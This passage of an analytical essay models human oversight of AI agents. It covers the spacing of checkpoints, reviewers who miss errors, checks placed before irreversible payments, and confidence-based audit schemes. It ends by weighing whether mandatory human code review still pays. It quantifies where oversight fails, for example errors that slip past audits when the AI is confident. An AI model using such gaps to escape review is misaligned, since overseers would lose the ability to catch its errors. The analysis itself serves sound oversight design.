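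Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the error came early in the task and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. Every trial in this comparison contained an error. At the accuracy rates Zhou and colleagues used to set the schedules, about a third of tasks would contain none, and extra checks would only slow those down. Other tasks would contain several errors, which makes early checks more useful.

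The results cover time and opinions, not how many errors participants missed. Most participants thought intermediate checks reduced errors, but the model can't be used to test this because it assumes every check is correct. It also assumes that once the user approves a step, all earlier steps are correct.

In the earlier study, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of the 40 trials. Two involved hotel bookings where it was unclear what counted as wrong. In the other three, participants saw that something had gone wrong in Overcooked but couldn't find the first mistake, partly because they expected the agent to correct itself. Some of the 40 trials may have contained no error, so the failure rate among trials with an error was at least 12.5%.

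An intermediate check saves less time when the user misses errors. In the 16-step task at 98% accuracy, a perfect check at the halfway point saves about 15 seconds, more than the 10 seconds it takes. If the user misses 40% of errors there but notices at the end that the result is wrong, the check saves only about 9 seconds, less than it takes. This is because she catches fewer errors early and, after a miss, starts her search in the wrong half of the task.

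An older model for computer systems also assumes that checks catch every error. In *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013), a program verifies its data just before saving a copy, so it can always return to a correct one. If the verification missed 40% of errors, the saved copy could contain an error. An agent that returns to the last approved step has the same problem, which is a reason to keep older versions as well.

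### More checks or more looks at the same work

Suppose an agent makes one error during a task, and a reviewer checks the work at K equally spaced points, the last at the end. The error is equally likely to be in any of the K resulting segments, and the reviewer finds it with probability d each time she examines the segment that contains it.

If each check covers only the work since the last one, she examines every segment once. She misses the error with probability 1 − d, or 40% when d is 0.6, whatever K is. Extra checks don't catch more errors, but they reduce rework because she finds the error sooner if she finds it at all. After she finds an error, the agent has to redo, on average, half of the task with one check and an eighth with four.

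If each check covers everything so far, she examines the first segment K times and the last segment once. With independent misses, the chance of escape is

(1 − d) [1 − (1 − d)^K] / (K d)

The table also shows what happens if she has the blind spot from the earlier example and can never recognize a quarter of errors.

| Checks | Escape, new work only | Escape, everything so far | Escape, everything so far, with blind spot | Total reading for everything so far |
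|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 1 task |
| 2 | 40% | 28% | 34% | 1.5 tasks |
| 4 | 40% | 16% | 30% | 2.5 tasks |
| 8 | 40% | 8% | 27% | 4.5 tasks |

If a reviewer checks the task at four points and rereads everything so far each time, they read two and a half times as much as in a single review. Two full reviews at the end would catch as many errors with less reading, but would catch them later. A better compromise is to check only new work at the first three points and review the whole task at the end. This takes 1.75 times the reading of a single review, and 22% of errors escape if misses are independent. With the blind spot, 31% escape, so a company would do better to give the final review to someone who works differently.

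### How smaller segments change detection

The calculation assumes that d stays the same however short the segments are. In Zhou and colleagues' test, each check took 38% less time on average with the model's schedule, because participants had less work to consider. Reviewers may notice errors more easily in a short segment, but several other factors make errors harder to notice.

Each check takes some time to set up, as before. Suppose the reviewer has 20 minutes for the whole task and needs 2 minutes to start each check. With a single check, she has 18 minutes to search and finds 60% of errors. With four checks, each covering only the work done since the last one, she would have 12 minutes to search and, under the exponential search law, would find only 46%.

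Errors are also rarer in short segments, and reviewers tend to miss a larger share of them when they are rare. If 2% of tasks contain an error, only 0.5% of quarter-task segments do. More checks also mean more false alarms. If each check has a 3% chance of a false alarm, a sound task has an 11% chance of at least one over four checks.

Some errors aren't visible within any one segment. For example, an agent may rename a database field early in a task and use the old name much later. A reviewer who reads only the new work at each checkpoint may miss the mismatch, so at least one check should cover the whole task.

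A better display of the agent's steps may save reviewers time without raising d. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and became more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

### Steps that cannot be undone

A check after an irreversible step is too late to prevent the harm. Suppose an agent makes an error in preparing a payment that it will send halfway through its task. If the only check is at the end, the wrong payment always goes out. One check just before the payment would miss the error 40% of the time, and two independent checks there would both miss it 16% of the time.

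*pAI-Econ-claude* (2026), a system in which AI agents help develop economic theory, follows this principle. Its designers place human checkpoints according to how disruptive a late reversal would be, since researchers don't have time to check every stage. Zhou and colleagues similarly suggest that future versions of their model include mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. Their current model accounts only for time, so it would skip a check before a payment if the agent were 99% accurate.

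The best place for a human checkpoint depends on the reviewer's skill as well as the agent's accuracy. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) models work that succeeds only if all three of its stages are correct. Each stage has its own AI error rate and its own specialist, who corrects an error with some probability. Suppose the AI makes errors in 10% of cases at one stage, where the specialist corrects 30% of them, and in 6% of cases at another, where the specialist corrects 80%. Reviewing the less reliable stage prevents errors in 3% of cases, while reviewing the more reliable one prevents them in 4.8%. The company should therefore review the more reliable stage first, unless reviewing the less reliable one would teach the specialist or the AI enough to make up the difference. The paper's model includes both kinds of learning.

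### Spacing checks to learn where errors begin

Checks can also help a company find which stage of a process causes failures. According to *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026), each stage partly hides what happened before it, so the evidence that final results provide about an early stage shrinks by a factor η with every later stage. The number of results needed to tell whether that early stage works properly therefore grows exponentially with its distance from the final test.

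In one example, a semiconductor factory has 50 stages and 10,000 test wafers. If η is 0.85, the final test gives reliable evidence for only the last 48 stages or so, so the factory needs at least one earlier inspection. If η is 0.90, the final test is enough.

When every stage hides the same amount of evidence, equally spaced inspections are best for the stage that is hardest to assess. When stages differ, the factory should put each inspection as late as it can while still getting enough evidence about every stage since the previous inspection. This places inspections closer together where evidence disappears fastest. Both rules are for learning about the process from many items. A company trying to catch errors in a single task may have good reason to space checks unevenly, for example by putting one just before a payment.

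Emadi's main results assume accurate inspections, but a remark in an appendix extends them to inspections with misses and false alarms. These errors weaken the evidence from each inspection, so inspections have to be closer together. For a reviewer with d = 0.6 and a false alarm rate of 3%, the formula implies that at most 43% of the evidence remains. The factory would need to use about 2.3 times as many wafers or shorten the longest stretch between inspections from 48 stages to about 43. One inspection at the midpoint would still be enough in the example.

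### Audits that depend on the AI's confidence

A company can have people check the decisions an AI seems least sure about, instead of checking at fixed points. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) gives methods for doing this with a guarantee. The simplest method sends an auditor every decision with a confidence score below some threshold, along with a small random share of the rest. If the auditor finds an error in the random share, the threshold rises sharply, so the auditor sees more decisions, but if the error is in a decision below the threshold, the threshold falls slightly.

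The company chooses a target α for the share of errors that nobody audits. The actual share differs from α by at most

(1/step size + 1/spot-check share) / number of errors

The step size controls how far the threshold moves, even if the confidence scores are poor or the AI changes over time. But this assumes that the auditor corrects every error she sees, and Gibbs and colleagues leave the case of fallible auditors to future work.

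If the auditor finds each error with the same probability d, the share of errors that nobody audits still approaches α. However, some errors now escape after an audit, and the total share that escapes is

1 − d(1 − α)

With α at 10% and d at 0.6, 46% of errors escape. Auditing every decision would only lower this to 40%. A company can't reduce it to 10% or less by this method unless d is at least 0.9.

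The guarantee weakens further if the auditor tends to miss the errors about which the AI is confident. Suppose there are 20 errors. Ten have low confidence scores, and the auditor would find 90% of them. The other ten have high scores, and she would find 30%. The method can learn only from the 12 errors she would find. With α at 25%, it could end up auditing all the low-confidence decisions and almost none of the others, because that leaves out only 3 of those 12. But half of all 20 errors would then go unaudited, twice the target, and 55% would go undetected.

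The guarantee is also looser when errors are rare. At the running example's defect rate, an agent makes about 200 defective changes in ten months. With 5% spot-checks, the guarantee still allows the unaudited share to differ from the target by at least 10 percentage points, or about 17 points if the auditor finds 60% of defects. Gibbs and colleagues tested their methods on two safety data sets where errors were much more common, with 21% and 30% of the AI responses unsafe. They also offer a version that limits unaudited errors as a share of all decisions, which works better when errors are rare.

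### Whether mandatory human code review still pays

Many companies require a person to approve every code change before merging it. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that AI agents should take over this job. He claims that agents can serve every purpose of code review at lower cost, that people reviewing AI code provide little real assurance and slow development, and that human review is already not worth doing for most routine changes. He cites a finding that developers at large organizations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review.

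Others want people to keep approving changes. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that developers merged 45% of pull requests reviewed only by AI agents and 68% of those reviewed only by people. It concludes that AI reviewers can't replace human ones and advises companies to require human approval. Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight remains necessary because testing before release can't cover everything an agent might do. Open-source projects generally allow AI assistance but require human involvement and accountability, according to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026).

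Agents already do much of the reviewing. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined agents' pull requests in popular repositories. Of those with a recorded review, 59% had reviews only from agents and 10% only from people. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that when a person looks at an agent's pull request, it is most often the person who gave the agent the task. That person may miss defects caused by mistakes in their own instructions.

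We can test these arguments with the break-even condition from earlier. A human review pays if the losses it prevents, p d E, exceed the cost of the review and its false alarms. Monperrus's strongest point is that agents' reviews lower p, the share of changes that are still defective when a person sees them, while the cost of the human reviewer's time stays the same. Agents' reviews may also lower d, if the remaining defects are harder to see. The table shows how much an escaped defect must cost for human review to pay, assuming a review costs $20, a false alarm costs $100 and the false alarm rate is 3%.

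| Defect rate before human review | Detection probability | Break-even cost of an escape |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6 | $1,910 |
| 1% | 0.6 | $3,830 |
| 1% | 0.4 | $5,740 |
| 0.2% | 0.4 | $28,700 |

So Monperrus is probably right about changes where an escaped defect would cost a few hundred dollars. Even with no automated review, human review in the running example is close to breaking even. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. If the cost of a review rose by the same proportion, human review in the example would lose the company about $1.30 per change instead of gaining $1.06. The extra rounds may also have caught more defects, in which case the benefit would rise too.

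For a change that could expose customer records at a cost of $100,000, human review would be worth its cost at any defect rate above about 0.06%, even with d at 0.4. Monperrus accepts this kind of exception in *The End of Code Review*, which keeps human review for security-critical code in regulated systems, lasting design decisions, and changes that depend on requirements the agents can't see.

But he has not shown that most other changes fall below the break-even point. He gives no figures for how many defects remain after agents' reviews or what share of the remaining defects human reviewers would find. Much of his evidence comes from SWE-bench, which tests how well agents fix reported problems, not how well they find defects in other agents' work. He acknowledges that agents may have the same blind spots, and calls for measuring what share of known defects they find and how many defects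 reach users.

An agent's review also costs money, even though it takes no human time. If a review costs $0.50 but raises a false alarm on 10% of sound changes, and each false alarm costs $100, the false alarms add nearly $10 per change. Many AI reviewers produce noisy feedback. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* found that 92% of the AI reviewers it evaluated scored below 60% on its measure of how much of their feedback was useful.

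But the same paper's merge rates don't show that human review is worthwhile. Merge rates don't measure how many defects reviewers missed, and people may choose to review the pull requests most likely to succeed. Mitchell and colleagues' argument doesn't justify reading every change either. They warn that constant oversight wears down the abilities it requires, which would lower d. They recommend asking for approval before consequential actions and grouping related actions so a person can judge them together.

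The remaining difficulty is deciding which changes are risky enough for human review. If an automated system recognizes 90% of the high-risk changes and a reviewer finds 60% of the defects in those, the reviewer catches only 54% of the defects in high-risk changes. A company can rely less on the system's judgment by setting rules for particular kinds of action, such as requiring approval for any change to payment code. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends giving agents more authority over one class of action at a time, while always keeping a minimum level of human approval. Good results in one class don't count as evidence for another, so an agent that has updated documentation for a year without mistakes would still need approval to delete a database.
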